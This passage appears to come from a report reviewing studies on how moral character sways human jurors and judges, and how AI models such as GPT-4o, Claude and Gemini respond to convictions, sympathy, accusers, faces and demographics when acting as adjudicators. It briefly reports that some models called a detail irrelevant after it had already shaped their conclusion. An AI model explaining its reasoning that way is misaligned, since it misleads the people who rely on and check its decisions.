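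A conviction can also change how jurors read the other evidence. *Asymmetries in prior conviction reasoning*, by Cowley and Colyer, reports experiments on child abuse cases, including one in which the victim's bruises matched a left-handed attacker. Mock jurors did not treat a defendant's left-handedness as more incriminating than right-handedness unless they also knew of a prior conviction. Knowing of the conviction made them notice a clue they should have used anyway, but it also led them to think of fewer alternative explanations. An auditor who asked only how much weight a fact-finder gave to the conviction would miss both effects.

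Evidence of good character can backfire when the other side challenges it. *How jurors use and misuse character evidence* (2004) reports two experiments in which testimony to the defendant's good character did not affect mock jurors' judgments of guilt, but cross-examination of the character witness did. The law assumes that jurors will use that questioning only to judge the witness, as the trial judge told Michelson's jury to do. The finding that good-character testimony had no effect is hard to reconcile with the leniency that Cheung and Lagnado found. One possible reason is that their participants heard a security guard testifying for the prosecution describe a specific kindness by the defendant, and people may discount praise from a witness the defendant chose.

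There is less evidence from civil cases. In *This Is Your Sword*, Stanchi and Bowen (2014) tested whether a plaintiff's prior conviction harms the plaintiff's case before mock jurors, and found no direct effect on the outcome or on the plaintiff's credibility. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary disputes about money, but less so for a claim that an insurer suspects is fraudulent, where the adjudicator has to decide whether someone committed a crime.

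The largest study supports those who trust juries. *Jury Reasoning in Joint and Separate Trials of Institutional Child Sexual Abuse* (Goodman-Delahunty, 2016), produced with Annie Cossins for an Australian public inquiry, reports on 90 mock juries made up of more than 1,000 people eligible for jury service. The researchers used ten filmed versions of a trial, all built on the same core evidence. In some versions, one complainant accused the defendant of sexual abuse. In others, three complainants did so in a joint trial, and the jury could use one complainant's evidence when deciding the charges involving another. Australian lawyers call this tendency evidence when it is used to show that the defendant tends to behave in a certain way.

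The inquiry's announcement, *Royal Commission releases world's largest study of jury behaviour*, reported that the juries did not reason in ways that were unfairly prejudicial to the defendant. The number of complainants did not overwhelm them, and they based their verdict on each count on the evidence relevant to it. Justice McClellan, the inquiry's chair, said at the launch, in *Jury reasoning in joint and separate trials of institutional child sexual abuse*, that judges' assumptions about juries had gone largely untested. As an example of how wrong untested assumptions can be, he said that for years judges expected victims of sexual assault to complain at the first reasonable opportunity and treated delay as a reason to doubt them. Research later showed that delay is common.

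This study conflicts with the others less than it first appears to. Three people describing similar abuse by the same man give a jury much better evidence than one old conviction for disorderly conduct, so a jury could rely on them heavily without prejudice. The juries also deliberated. A juror who says "he's obviously the type" may meet eleven people who want to talk about the evidence, whereas Cheung and Lagnado's participants answered alone, as an AI adjudicator usually does. And if the researchers divided the 90 juries evenly, only nine saw each version. A difference between five convictions in nine and eight in nine could easily be due to chance, although the researchers could learn more by combining versions and studying individual jurors. McClellan himself noted that a mock trial never exactly replicates a real one.

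### Judges deciding a question of law

Character should matter least to an appeal judge who only has to say what the law is. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested this by giving US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real one at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had sent weapons, fuel and other support to an armed group in Bosnia while knowing that the group was committing atrocities. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting its war crimes. Both sides agreed that he had not directed his help specifically at the crimes, so the judges only had to decide whether the law required this for a conviction.

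Spamann and Klöhn varied the defendant and the precedent that judges were given. Some judges read about Ante Horvat, a Croat who expressed deep regret about the bloodshed and later helped to lead a reconciliation commission. Others read about Borislav Vuković, a Serb who had mocked the tribunal and said his only regret was that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. These differences have no bearing on the definition of aiding and abetting. Each judge also received one of two earlier decisions by the same appeals chamber. One stated that help must be specifically directed at the crime, and the other rejected that requirement. Neither was strictly binding on these facts.

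Spamann and Klöhn's *Online Appendix* lists the individual decisions. Seven of 17 judges upheld Horvat's conviction (41%), and 13 of 15 upheld Vuković's (87%). The precedent made almost no difference. Nine of the 14 judges whose precedent favoured the general upheld the conviction anyway (64%), as did 11 of the 18 whose precedent favoured the prosecution (61%). Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the general's character. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, the statute and policy. One judge did mention Horvat's remorse but upheld his conviction.

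The gap of about 45 points is striking, but with so few judges, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 67 points. Three judges seem to have entered the wrong decision, since the reasons they gave support the opposite one. Correcting those entries narrows the gap to 40 points (9 of 17 against 14 of 15).

It is also uncertain whether character caused the gap. The two generals differed in nationality as well, and their allies besieged different cities. The siege of Sarajevo featured only in Vuković's case, and a judge who remembered news reports of it might have reacted to those memories. The prosecution's brief against Vuković included an extra paragraph urging the judges to make a strong statement, and Horvat's lawyers added one about leaders "forced by history to make difficult decisions". The experiment therefore measured the effect of a whole sympathetic or unsympathetic presentation.

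Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 students at elite American law schools (*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making*, 2023). Unlike the judges' decisions, the students' decisions followed the precedent and showed no strong association with sympathy for the general. Perhaps students have learned to look for the authority that settles a question, while judges have learned how often a precedent can be distinguished and so feel freer to reach the result they think is just. The experiment can't confirm that explanation, but it does show that a vendor could make the same AI adjudicator look better or worse than "humans" by choosing which humans to test.

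Two larger studies found much smaller effects. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020), in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, extended the war-crimes experiment to 299 judges in seven countries, including the American sample. The judges upheld the unsympathetic general's conviction nine percentage points more often than the sympathetic general's. If the general's identity made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The gap among the American judges was around 45 points, so the gap among the others must have been only about five. Precedent had a smaller effect in the full sample, at five or six points.

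In *Law Matters*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They registered their analysis plan in advance so that they could not choose it after seeing the results. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did.

| Judges | Case | Effect of an unsympathetic party |
|---|---|---|
| US federal judges (32 recorded decisions) | War-crimes appeal | About 45 points |
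| 299 judges in seven countries | War-crimes appeal | Nine points |
| 61 US federal judges | Car accident | No evidence of an effect |

Chance probably explains some of this conflict, because small experiments that produce a striking result often overstate it. The cases also differ, since a general who gloats about the dead provokes stronger feelings than most parties to a car accident could. Still, the null result does not show that judges are immune. Earlier experiments, including those in *Heart Versus Head* (Rachlinski and colleagues, 2015), also found that sympathy for the parties sways judges. Judges also have difficulty ignoring evidence that they know is inadmissible. The best single estimate of the effect on a ruling of law is probably under ten points, though it could be larger when the party is repellent and the law is unsettled.

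### Choosing a human benchmark

An AI adjudicator needs a separate human benchmark for each kind of question it answers. Character most reliably affects people's wish to punish, but the law often lets character count there, so this effect is not necessarily contamination. On questions of fact, the effect seems to be small when the evidence is clear and larger when it is weak, so a buyer who tests a tool only on easy claims will learn little about how it handles disputed ones. On questions of law, character should have no effect, but its measured effect on people ranges from undetectable to about 45 points.

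None of these figures is precise enough to serve as a pass mark. Suppose judges uphold 75% of convictions for a sympathetic defendant and 84% for an unsympathetic one. Researchers would need about 620 judges, 310 for each version, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. The largest experiment had fewer than half that many. An auditor can run an AI adjudicator on the same file thousands of times at little cost, so auditors should soon be able to measure the size of its errors more precisely than anyone has measured those of judges.

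Even if the tool were less swayed by character than the average person, that would not settle whether to use it, because people differ in whom they dislike and in how much that affects their decisions. One claims handler may distrust a claimant with an old drug conviction, while the colleague who hears the appeal may not care about it. If an insurer uses the same model for the first decision and the appeal, the model may make the same error both times.

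## Tests of AI models on verdicts and legal rulings

Researchers have given AI models some of the cases already tried on judges and mock jurors. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to American federal judges, with the same four combinations of general and precedent. GPT-4o's rulings followed the precedent and did not depend on whether the general was sympathetic, so they were closer to those of the law students who had taken the test than to those of the judges.

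In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and, in another prompt, explicitly told it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o mentioned the sympathetic facts in its answers but called them legally irrelevant and followed the precedent. Posner and Saran regard this as a limitation because they think experienced judges are sometimes right to depart from strict rules. For someone worried about moral character contaminating legal judgments, it is a good result, since neither remorse nor mockery has any bearing on what aiding and abetting means.

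In a larger study, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored what would be just when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide on the basis of justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents changed little. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict a judge's decision, made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people.

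The wording of a tool's instructions therefore matters. If an insurer's prompt asks for "a fair outcome for honest customers", the model may weigh who seems honest, and Posner and Saran's result doesn't establish how that would affect its decisions.

### Which state's law applies?

In April 2026 Posner gave a lecture about these experiments and a later one. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the later experiment was about choice of law (which state's law governs a dispute with links to several states). Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, while the AI models made no such mistakes.

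Posner and Saran's experiment, published as *Silicon Formalism*, reuses the car accident case that Klerman and Spamann gave to 61 federal judges. A passenger was injured while a friend was driving, and the court had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a fixed rule or a more flexible standard. According to a post on a personal blog, the Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

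GPT-5 scored perfectly, so sympathy can't have swayed it in this case. But Klerman and Spamann had found no evidence that sympathy swayed the judges either, so the case is a weak test of whether a model can resist the influence of character. The judges' 52% is also hard to interpret, because Posner and Saran counted every departure from the law as an error, while acknowledging that a flexible standard gives judges some discretion to reach a different result.

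### Why a clean ruling doesn't show clean fact-finding

Both experiments involved a question of law, and nobody disputed the relevant facts. In the war-crimes appeal, GPT-4o only had to apply a legal test stated in one of the documents it was given, so character was logically irrelevant to the answer.

A person's character usually has some evidential value when the facts are in dispute. If a warehouse driver denies taking stock and no document in the file shows whether he did, his old theft conviction makes it slightly more likely that he took it. A model would therefore be wrong to dismiss the conviction as irrelevant. It has to give the conviction the right weight or, where the law bars the propensity inference, disregard it even though it is informative. A model that never lets sympathy affect how it reads a legal definition could still get this wrong.

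GPT-4o's training text may also have included discussions of the real tribunal case behind the war-crimes appeal and of Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, published in 2016. Much of that commentary treats the judges' response to sympathy as a failing, which could have made GPT-4o more likely to ignore sympathy here than in a new insurance claim.

For the arson file, these experiments are much stronger evidence about the fourth question, what the policy pays, than about whether the policyholder set the fire.

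### Five accusers instead of one

In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) asked three AI models for verdicts on disputed facts, using an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial that other researchers had given to human mock jurors. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the time between the alleged assault and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model built to reason at length before answering, each responded 32 times to every version. Each of the 2,304 responses gave a probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and a verdict.

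| Change in the transcript | Odds ratio for a guilty verdict | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Five accusers instead of one | 18.2 | 12.9 to 25.9 |
| Report after 5 years instead of 35 | 1.60 | 1.25 to 2.05 |
| White defendant instead of Black | 1.58 | 1.29 to 1.93 |
| Dentist instead of landscaper | 1.25 | 1.02 to 1.53 |

Sun and colleagues found that the odds of a guilty verdict were 18 times as high with five accusers as with one, though they describe the verdict as 18 times more likely, which treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. The models returned guilty verdicts in 21% of all responses, so an odds ratio of 18 implies guilty verdicts in roughly 3% of responses with one accuser and 39% with five. The number of accusers still had by far the largest effect in the experiment, accounting for about 35% of the variation in guilt ratings, compared with about 2% for the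 defendant's race.

This comparison is the closest any of these experiments comes to propensity evidence. Sun and colleagues seem too harsh in treating the models' response as a bias that rests on a logical fallacy. If five people who have never met each say that the same man assaulted them, either he did it at least once or an unusual number of people have made the same false accusation, so a careful fact-finder should become more confident. How much more depends on whether the accusers are independent, which is why the Canadian court in *Handy* cared that two of the women had talked about compensation. For example, if confidence rose from 57% to 71% (invented figures), the likelihood ratio would be about 1.8, which is low for four additional accusers who were strangers to one another and far too high for four who had agreed on a story.

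Whether an effect of a given size is proper also depends on the law or rules the tool applies. American and English courts may allow the propensity inference in sexual-offence cases, but the same reasoning would be contamination in an insurance fraud claim if the insurer had adopted the American pattern.

Sun and colleagues also examined why the additional accusers raised the ratings. Before giving a verdict, each model rated how far the man "would engage in sexual assault in a wide variety of situations", which is close to the propensity inference. It also rated the accuser's credibility, which independent support can raise without any conclusion about the man's character. Both ratings were higher with five accusers, and both were associated with higher ratings of guilt. The number of accusers correlated more strongly with the propensity rating (0.58) than with the credibility rating (0.23).

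This method's questions may have encouraged the reasoning they were meant to detect. One asked whether the defendant was a typical sex offender, so a model that answered it had already written down a view of his character before giving its verdict. But the questions can't be the whole explanation, because a pilot study without them, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also found higher guilt ratings when there were several accusers.

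The models required more proof to convict than people did. Their average guilt rating was about 64, compared with 59 for the human mock jurors, but they returned guilty verdicts less than half as often (21% against 49%). A high standard of proof protects defendants in general, but it doesn't rule out moral prejudice. Sun and colleagues analysed ratings and verdicts separately. Comparing the two would show whether the models convicted at a lower rating when there were five accusers.

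Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks the least biased of the three because its answers barely varied. Nearly all its guilt ratings were close to 62, and the published regressions imply that it returned almost no guilty verdicts. This should worry a buyer, because a tool that gives everybody the same answer will seem unaffected by character even though its answers don't respond to anything else in the file either.

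Sun and colleagues also showed the models two versions of the transcript side by side and asked which defendant was more likely to be guilty. In these pairs, o1-preview consistently chose the landscaper over the dentist. When the models read one version at a time, they were slightly harsher on the dentist, and the three models did not differ significantly in this. The separate readings are better evidence of how an AI adjudicator would behave, since it decides one claim at a time.

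### Newer models playing jurors

If character has the most influence when the evidence is balanced, a good test needs difficult cases. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduces JuryBench, a test set of 500 such cases under American criminal law. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Wu had 20 models play jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and collected 432,000 decisions. On average, the most common outcome in a case received about 65% of the decisions, and only three of the 500 cases were unanimous.

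The models decided each case with and without a courtroom statement of about 15 sentences, in which the defendant asked for sympathy, expressed remorse or justified the act. Wu measured the effect on a severity scale from 0, for not guilty, to 15, for the gravest charges. The statement made verdicts more severe on average for 15 of the 20 models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Lighter verdict after the statement | Heavier verdict | No change | Average change in severity |
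|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.0% | 5.3% | 79.7% | 0.55 lighter |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.4% | 7.0% | 85.5% | 0.05 heavier |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.8% | 9.0% | 82.2% | 0.11 heavier |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 13.7% | 78.5% | 0.39 heavier |
| Qwen3 | 11.2% | 18.9% | 69.9% | 0.59 heavier |

Wu compares this with research in which emotional appeals made human jurors suspicious. But the statements also make factual claims. In Wu's example, a woman whose partner died of a stab wound says that he came at her with a bottle and that she only thought about making him stop. This supports a claim of self-defence, but it also comes close to admitting that she stabbed him. A fact-finder could reasonably use it to support a lighter or a heavier verdict, so a heavier one isn't necessarily a reaction to her apparent character.

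Some of the changes may be random. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, lighter and heavier verdicts were almost equally common, as one would expect if the statement had no effect and the model's answers varied from run to run. Running the identical file twice would show how often the verdict changes by chance. The lopsided results for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 are harder to explain by chance. Those two models' verdicts shifted in opposite directions, so a buyer can't assume that one vendor's model will respond like another's.

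Wu also found that the simulated jurors were harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds were opposite to their own, and that a juror's assigned politics strongly affected the severity of the verdict. An AI adjudicator doesn't normally play a character as these models did, but the results are a reason not to give it one. An instruction such as "you are a veteran fraud investigator" may give the model an investigator's suspicions along with the expertise.

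Neither Wu nor Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of an old conviction on a verdict, which is the effect a test of the warehouse driver's case would most need to measure. Five live accusations are evidence about the charge or very similar conduct, whereas a ten-year-old theft conviction is mainly evidence about the driver, so the size of the accusations' effect can't be used to estimate the conviction's. A model could respond sensibly to additional witnesses and still overrate convictions, or do the reverse. For now, the case for expecting an old conviction to distort a model's verdict rests on analogy with human jurors and on evidence that models readily rate a defendant's propensity when asked.

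### Sentences and awards

Penalties are harder to interpret, because the law often lets character affect them. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by varying details that should make no difference. They started from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, ethnicity or education, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The 65 kinds of detail had 161 possible values in total, which produced 177,100 versions. If a detail could legally matter for a crime, they left that crime out when testing that detail. For example, they did not test the effect of a defendant's occupation in bribery cases, since taking bribes may depend on holding a certain job.

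Sixteen models then set a prison term for each version, and Hu and colleagues compared the terms within each case. They found bias in every model, and it was stronger for demographic details than for others. A model's size, release date and country of origin had no significant effect, so a buyer has no good reason to expect a newer model to solve the problem.

They also found that models which predicted the real sentences more accurately tended to show more bias. "Accurate" here means close to what human judges decided, so if those judges gave longer terms to some groups for bad reasons, a model can improve its score by doing the same. Skewed fraud records create the same problem for an insurer's tool. This result therefore weakens the case for exempting accurate AI adjudicators from the character rules.

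Less consistent models showed less bias, but this is weak evidence that they are fairer, because inconsistency can hide bias. If the prison term for one crime varies between 10 and 40 months whenever anything in the file changes, a steady two-month difference between groups will be hard to detect.

A much smaller study shows how such variation can distort a comparison. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with ten runs for each version of a case. In an employment discrimination case, the models awarded employees 1.6 to 3.1 times as much when the employer was a prestigious company. Liu's human benchmark is a threefold difference. Some of the gap may be legitimate, because employees of a prestigious company probably earn more and so lose more when it treats them unlawfully.

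Gemini had the largest ratio, with average awards of $74.5 million against the prestigious company and $24.3 million against the ordinary one. Liu reports that one Gemini award was $325 million, which must have been against the prestigious company because the ten awards against the ordinary one total only $243 million. If the prestigious company also received ten awards, leaving out the largest lowers its average to about $47 million, which reduces the ratio from 3.1 to 1.9 and cuts the $50 million gap by more than half.

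Other comparisons in Liu's study gave smaller or mixed results. In one, the models sentenced either a doctor or a receptionist for embezzling money from patients. DeepSeek gave the doctor 3.1 years and the receptionist 2.1 years. With the ChatGPT models and Gemini, the two sentences differed by about three months or less, in no consistent direction, and Claude gave no usable answer. In another, an expert witness came from either Yale or Ohio State. The models rated a death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely on a ten-point scale with the Ohio State witness, compared with 1.5 points in Liu's human benchmark. Ratings ranged from 3 to 9 between runs, so ten runs are too few to distinguish differences this small from chance. Liu also found that models rated a person's morals more highly after somebody wronged her, which is a judgment of character rather than a verdict.

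### A tilt that affects everyone

An AI adjudicator can be unfair without responding to character. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 140,000 legal memos about 20 real police reports of shoplifting and drug offences. They varied the suspect's name and race, whether the prompt came from a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, and how much context it included. They also wrote a second version of each report with a clear legal flaw, such as an unconstitutional act by the police.

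GPT-3.5 recommended prosecution almost regardless of what Pulvino and colleagues changed, though they had expected to find racial bias. It did so even in memos for the defence lawyer, and for reports with very little evidence or in which the police had broken the law. The huge number of memos came from only 20 reports, so they are good evidence of how GPT-3.5 handled those cases but weaker evidence of how it would handle others.

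GPT-3.5 is an old model, and only a new test could show whether current models are as insensitive to the facts. Pulvino and colleagues concede that later models probably reason better about law, but suggest that this could bring a different problem. They compare older models to a low-resolution camera. GPT-3.5 may have detected little more than that the text described a crime, and so missed what a suspect's name implied. A more capable model might notice both the legal flaw and the implication of the name. By the same reasoning, it might give more weight to a handler's remark about a policyholder's affair. This is conjecture, and Hu and colleagues' finding that release date made no significant difference to bias is some evidence against it.

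A general tilt and contamination need different tests. Contamination appears as a gap between the tool's decisions on matched case files, which are versions of one case that differ only in the character information. A tilt affects both versions equally, so the gap can be zero even if the tool treats everyone badly. Finding a tilt requires comparing the tool's decisions with correct ones, or checking whether its decisions change when the evidence does, as Pulvino and colleagues did using flawed reports.

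A strong tilt can also hide contamination. Suppose a claims tool refuses 97% of doubtful claims from people without a fraud marker and 98% from people with one. The gap is only one percentage point, mainly because the tool already refuses nearly all of these claims. If the vendor then corrects the tilt, the rates might fall to 40% and 60%, which would make the marker's influence obvious. A buyer should therefore repeat the contamination test after any such correction, even if the tool passed it before.

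## Tests of AI models on trust, suspicion and blame

To decide whether the warehouse driver took the stock, an AI adjudicator has to settle smaller questions, such as whether his story is believable and who else had a reason to steal. A person's moral character can distort these answers even when the verdict stays the same. Researchers have tested several of these smaller judgments separately, mostly with puzzles and short stories simpler than a claim file.

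### Enemies in a murder mystery

Lee, Kang and Shin (2026), in *Can We Entrust Justice to AI?*, tested how models choose whom to suspect. They added details about gender, race or relationships to neutrally worded murder mysteries and examined how stable the models' reasoning remained. The details influenced every model. Hostile relationships disturbed the reasoning significantly more than race or gender, which had relatively little effect.

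Across all the models, Lee and colleagues found cases in which a model labeled a detail irrelevant after it had already influenced the conclusion. Even when the conclusion stayed correct, the added details had often changed the reasoning behind it. The largest model was the most stable, but several small models did better than much larger ones. Buyers therefore can't rely on size, which is consistent with what Hu and colleagues found for prison terms.

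Lee and colleagues think developers have concentrated on bias about identity and neglected bias about relationships. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap between the two is that hostility is better evidence. A suspect's race is almost no evidence of whether he killed a particular person, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1. But suppose that 40% of killers had quarrelled openly with their victims, compared with 10% of innocent suspects (invented figures). The quarrel would then have a likelihood ratio of 4 and should raise the probability of guilt from 20% to 50%. A model that reacted equally to race and to a feud would be making a serious mistake about one of them.

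This defence of the models only goes so far. In a puzzle with a correct answer, the clues determine who did it, and a feud that leads a model to name someone else has received too much weight. The defence also can't excuse a model that uses the feud and calls it irrelevant. If the feud is good evidence of motive, the model should say that it relied on it, so that the suspect can answer the point. (How to catch a false explanation is a separate problem, which needs its own tests.)

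### When hostility is evidence of motive

Whether hostility counts as contamination depends mainly on its target. American law allows evidence of motive, and a grudge against the victim is a motive. Considering a grudge needn't involve judging character, since a mild and decent person can hate a business partner who cheated her. "He quarrels with everyone" is a claim about character, and using it to suggest that he attacked this victim is a propensity inference.

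Hostility can also affect whom to believe. If the bitter former wife of the policyholder in the arson file phones the insurer to say he talked about burning the house down, her bitterness is a reason to examine her account carefully, but it isn't evidence that he set the fire. A handler's note that he shouted at the claims desk is even weaker evidence of arson, because most people whose claims are delayed have a reason to be angry, including those whose fires really were caused by faulty wiring.

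A test could separate these uses by varying whom the suspect has quarrelled with. In one version he has quarrelled with the victim, and in the other he has quarrelled just as fiercely with someone unconnected to the case. If the model becomes equally suspicious in both versions, it is probably treating the quarrel as a sign of bad character. If it becomes more suspicious only when the quarrel was with the victim, it is treating the quarrel as a motive, though it may still give that motive too much weight. Without this comparison, a finding that hostile relationships disturb a model's reasoning doesn't show how much of the effect is legally objectionable.

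### Whom to trust

In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (2025), Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem compared how much five OpenAI and Google models and 1,000 people trusted someone in five situations: rating a manager, lending to a business owner, donating to the founder of a nonprofit, booking days with a trip guide, and leaving children with a babysitter. They described the person to be trusted as high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity, and varied the person's age, gender and religion. The models made 43,200 simulated decisions. The study has since appeared in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*, according to the Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026).

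Models and people both favoured those who were competent and honest, but the models did so more strongly. On average, the models scored managers described as having high integrity 3.22 points above those with low integrity, while the gap for human participants was 1.28 points. In the loan scenario, the correlation between integrity and the amount lent ranged from 0.25 to 0.59 across the models. For people it was 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

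The difference in correlations probably exaggerates how much more the borrower's honesty affected the models than the people. Two hundred people differ in how freely they lend money, which obscures the effect of honesty. Hundreds of answers from one model to the same question vary much less in this way. Lerman and Dover acknowledge this mismatch, and also that measuring a model's view of the person and its decision in the same session could inflate the correlation between them. The gap in the manager scores is better evidence that the models reacted more strongly, because it compares averages.

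The models were less prone than the human participants to the halo effect, the tendency to let one good or bad quality affect how we judge a person's other qualities. The participants' ratings of competence, kindness and honesty rose and fell together. The models rated the three qualities more independently, though some showed a stronger halo effect than others. Credentials also swayed the models in Liu's study less than they sway people.

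A weak halo effect is desirable in an AI adjudicator. If the driver's old theft makes him seem dishonest, it shouldn't also make him seem a careless driver when the dispute is about a dented van. But a weak halo effect doesn't protect him when the charge is theft, because dishonesty bears on that accusation, and the models responded more strongly than people did to descriptions of integrity.

Lending money and choosing a babysitter, like pricing insurance, require a prediction rather than a finding about one event, and character is a good basis for predicting behaviour. Lerman and Dover's results therefore show that models notice and use character, but not that they would misuse it in a case where the law restricts it.

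The models' responses to demographic details are harder to defend, because those details should not have affected the decisions. Most of the models recommended lending a man about $5,000 more on average than a woman. Describing the borrower as Jewish rather than Christian raised the loan by roughly $2,000 to $14,000, depending on the model. People showed weaker and less consistent effects, but the study had only about 200 participants in each situation and could have missed moderate ones. There was little sign of such bias in the manager scenario, and the models sometimes differed in which traits they favored. An auditor who tested a tool on one kind of decision could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about another.

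According to the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, Germani and Spitale found that models' evaluations of a text depend strongly on who supposedly wrote it, and that even the author's nationality can bias them. An adjudicator weighing two witness statements can properly give some weight to the source, because an eyewitness is better placed than someone repeating gossip, but nationality gives no comparable reason to believe one of them.

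### Character read from faces

A person's face gives almost no information about what they may have done, whereas hostility and dishonesty give at least some. People judge character from facial features quickly and confidently, but research has found little or no basis for doing so. If a photograph changes an AI adjudicator's view of someone's honesty, the change is almost entirely error.

In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) ran 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials. They mainly used computer-generated faces that earlier researchers had altered in small steps to look more or less trustworthy or competent to people. The models saw two versions of a face and had to choose one.

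In the first seven experiments, GPT-4o picked the face that people would consider more competent 88% of the time and the one they would consider more trustworthy 73% of the time. It made similar choices for related traits, such as laziness and sincerity. When asked which monkey was more trustworthy, it chose one that people had rated as nice over one rated as mean in 66% of trials.

The sixth experiment comes closest to a finding of guilt. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking, or to run a Ponzi scheme. GPT-4o chose the person with the less trustworthy-looking face in 69% of trials. The figure was 91% when the two faces differed most and 53%, indistinguishable from guessing, when they differed least.

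The last six experiments tested newer models on judging people's competence and on choosing someone to run a university, receive an investment or manage a retirement portfolio.

| Model | Called the competent-looking face more competent | Recommended the competent-looking person |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 96% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

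All three newer models relied on faces more than GPT-4o did when making recommendations. Lehr and colleagues didn't repeat the crime questions with these models, so the table doesn't show that they are worse than GPT-4o at judging guilt.

These percentages measure how consistently a model prefers a face, not how strongly. If a model puts the probability that one person is the fraudster at 51% and the other at 49%, it could still pick the first every time. Lehr and colleagues estimate that people would choose the expected face as more competent about 63% of the time, well below GPT-4o's 88%. They also found that when GPT-4o rated faces one at a time on a nine-point scale, differences in the faces explained 81% of the variation in its ratings, compared with less than 4% for people. That is also mainly a measure of consistency, since people disagree with one another about faces. Neither comparison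 measures how far a photograph would shift a model's estimate of the probability that a claim is fraudulent.

The set-up also encouraged the models to guess. The instructions told them to rely on their instincts when they were uncertain, and Lehr and colleagues had dropped the crime questions that GPT-4o refused to answer in a pilot. A claim file would contain other evidence, which might outweigh the effect of a face. But a file often includes a copy of a driving licence or a still from a security camera, and a model can process the face in it without being asked to. An insurer would lose little by keeping such images away from any part of the tool that assesses honesty.

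### What someone intended

Theft and fraud require proof of intention. Whether someone acted intentionally is supposed to be a factual question, but a person's moral view of what happened can affect their answer. In the standard example, a company chairman approves a profitable plan after hearing that it will harm the environment, and says he doesn't care about the environment at all. Most people say he harmed it intentionally. When the plan will help the environment instead and he is just as indifferent, most say he didn't help it intentionally. Philosophers and psychologists call this the Knobe effect, after its discoverer, Joshua Knobe.

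*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compares pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Pretrained models have only learned to predict text, and fine-tuning trains them further, typically to follow instructions and give answers that people like. The pretrained versions rated good and bad side effects as about equally intentional. Fine-tuning strengthened the Knobe effect, the tendency to judge bad side effects as more intentional than good ones, in all three models, most of all in Gemma. In the human data used for comparison, people gave bad side effects an average intention rating of 7.62 and good ones 4.47.

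The outcome in these stories was bad, and the person's past didn't vary. A model with this tendency might decide that a policyholder who left a heater on "intended" the fire because the fire was so destructive. An old fraud conviction might or might not increase the effect. Character's effect on ratings of intention faded during Cheung and Lagnado's theft trial, so any such effect in models may not last either.

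### Who caused the harm

People also let rule-breaking affect their judgments of cause. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a merry-go-round horse that can support only one child. Suzy is sitting on it. Billy isn't allowed on but climbs up anyway, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused it to break, although it took both children's weight to break it.

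Nie and colleagues collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers and asked 25 people about each. The questions were about causes for 144 of the stories, and about whether an action was morally permissible for the rest. When an event in a story was abnormal, people were about 25 percentage points more likely to call it the cause. This effect was even larger in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, but absent in several small models. People also gave more weight to broken rules than to unusual events, as did GPT-4 and an early Claude, while text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT tended to do the opposite.

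GPT-4 matched the human answer to the causal questions 43% of the time when the possible answers were yes, no and ambiguous. The models tested are now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful for its method. A single agreement score would not have shown that two models could disagree with people for opposite reasons.
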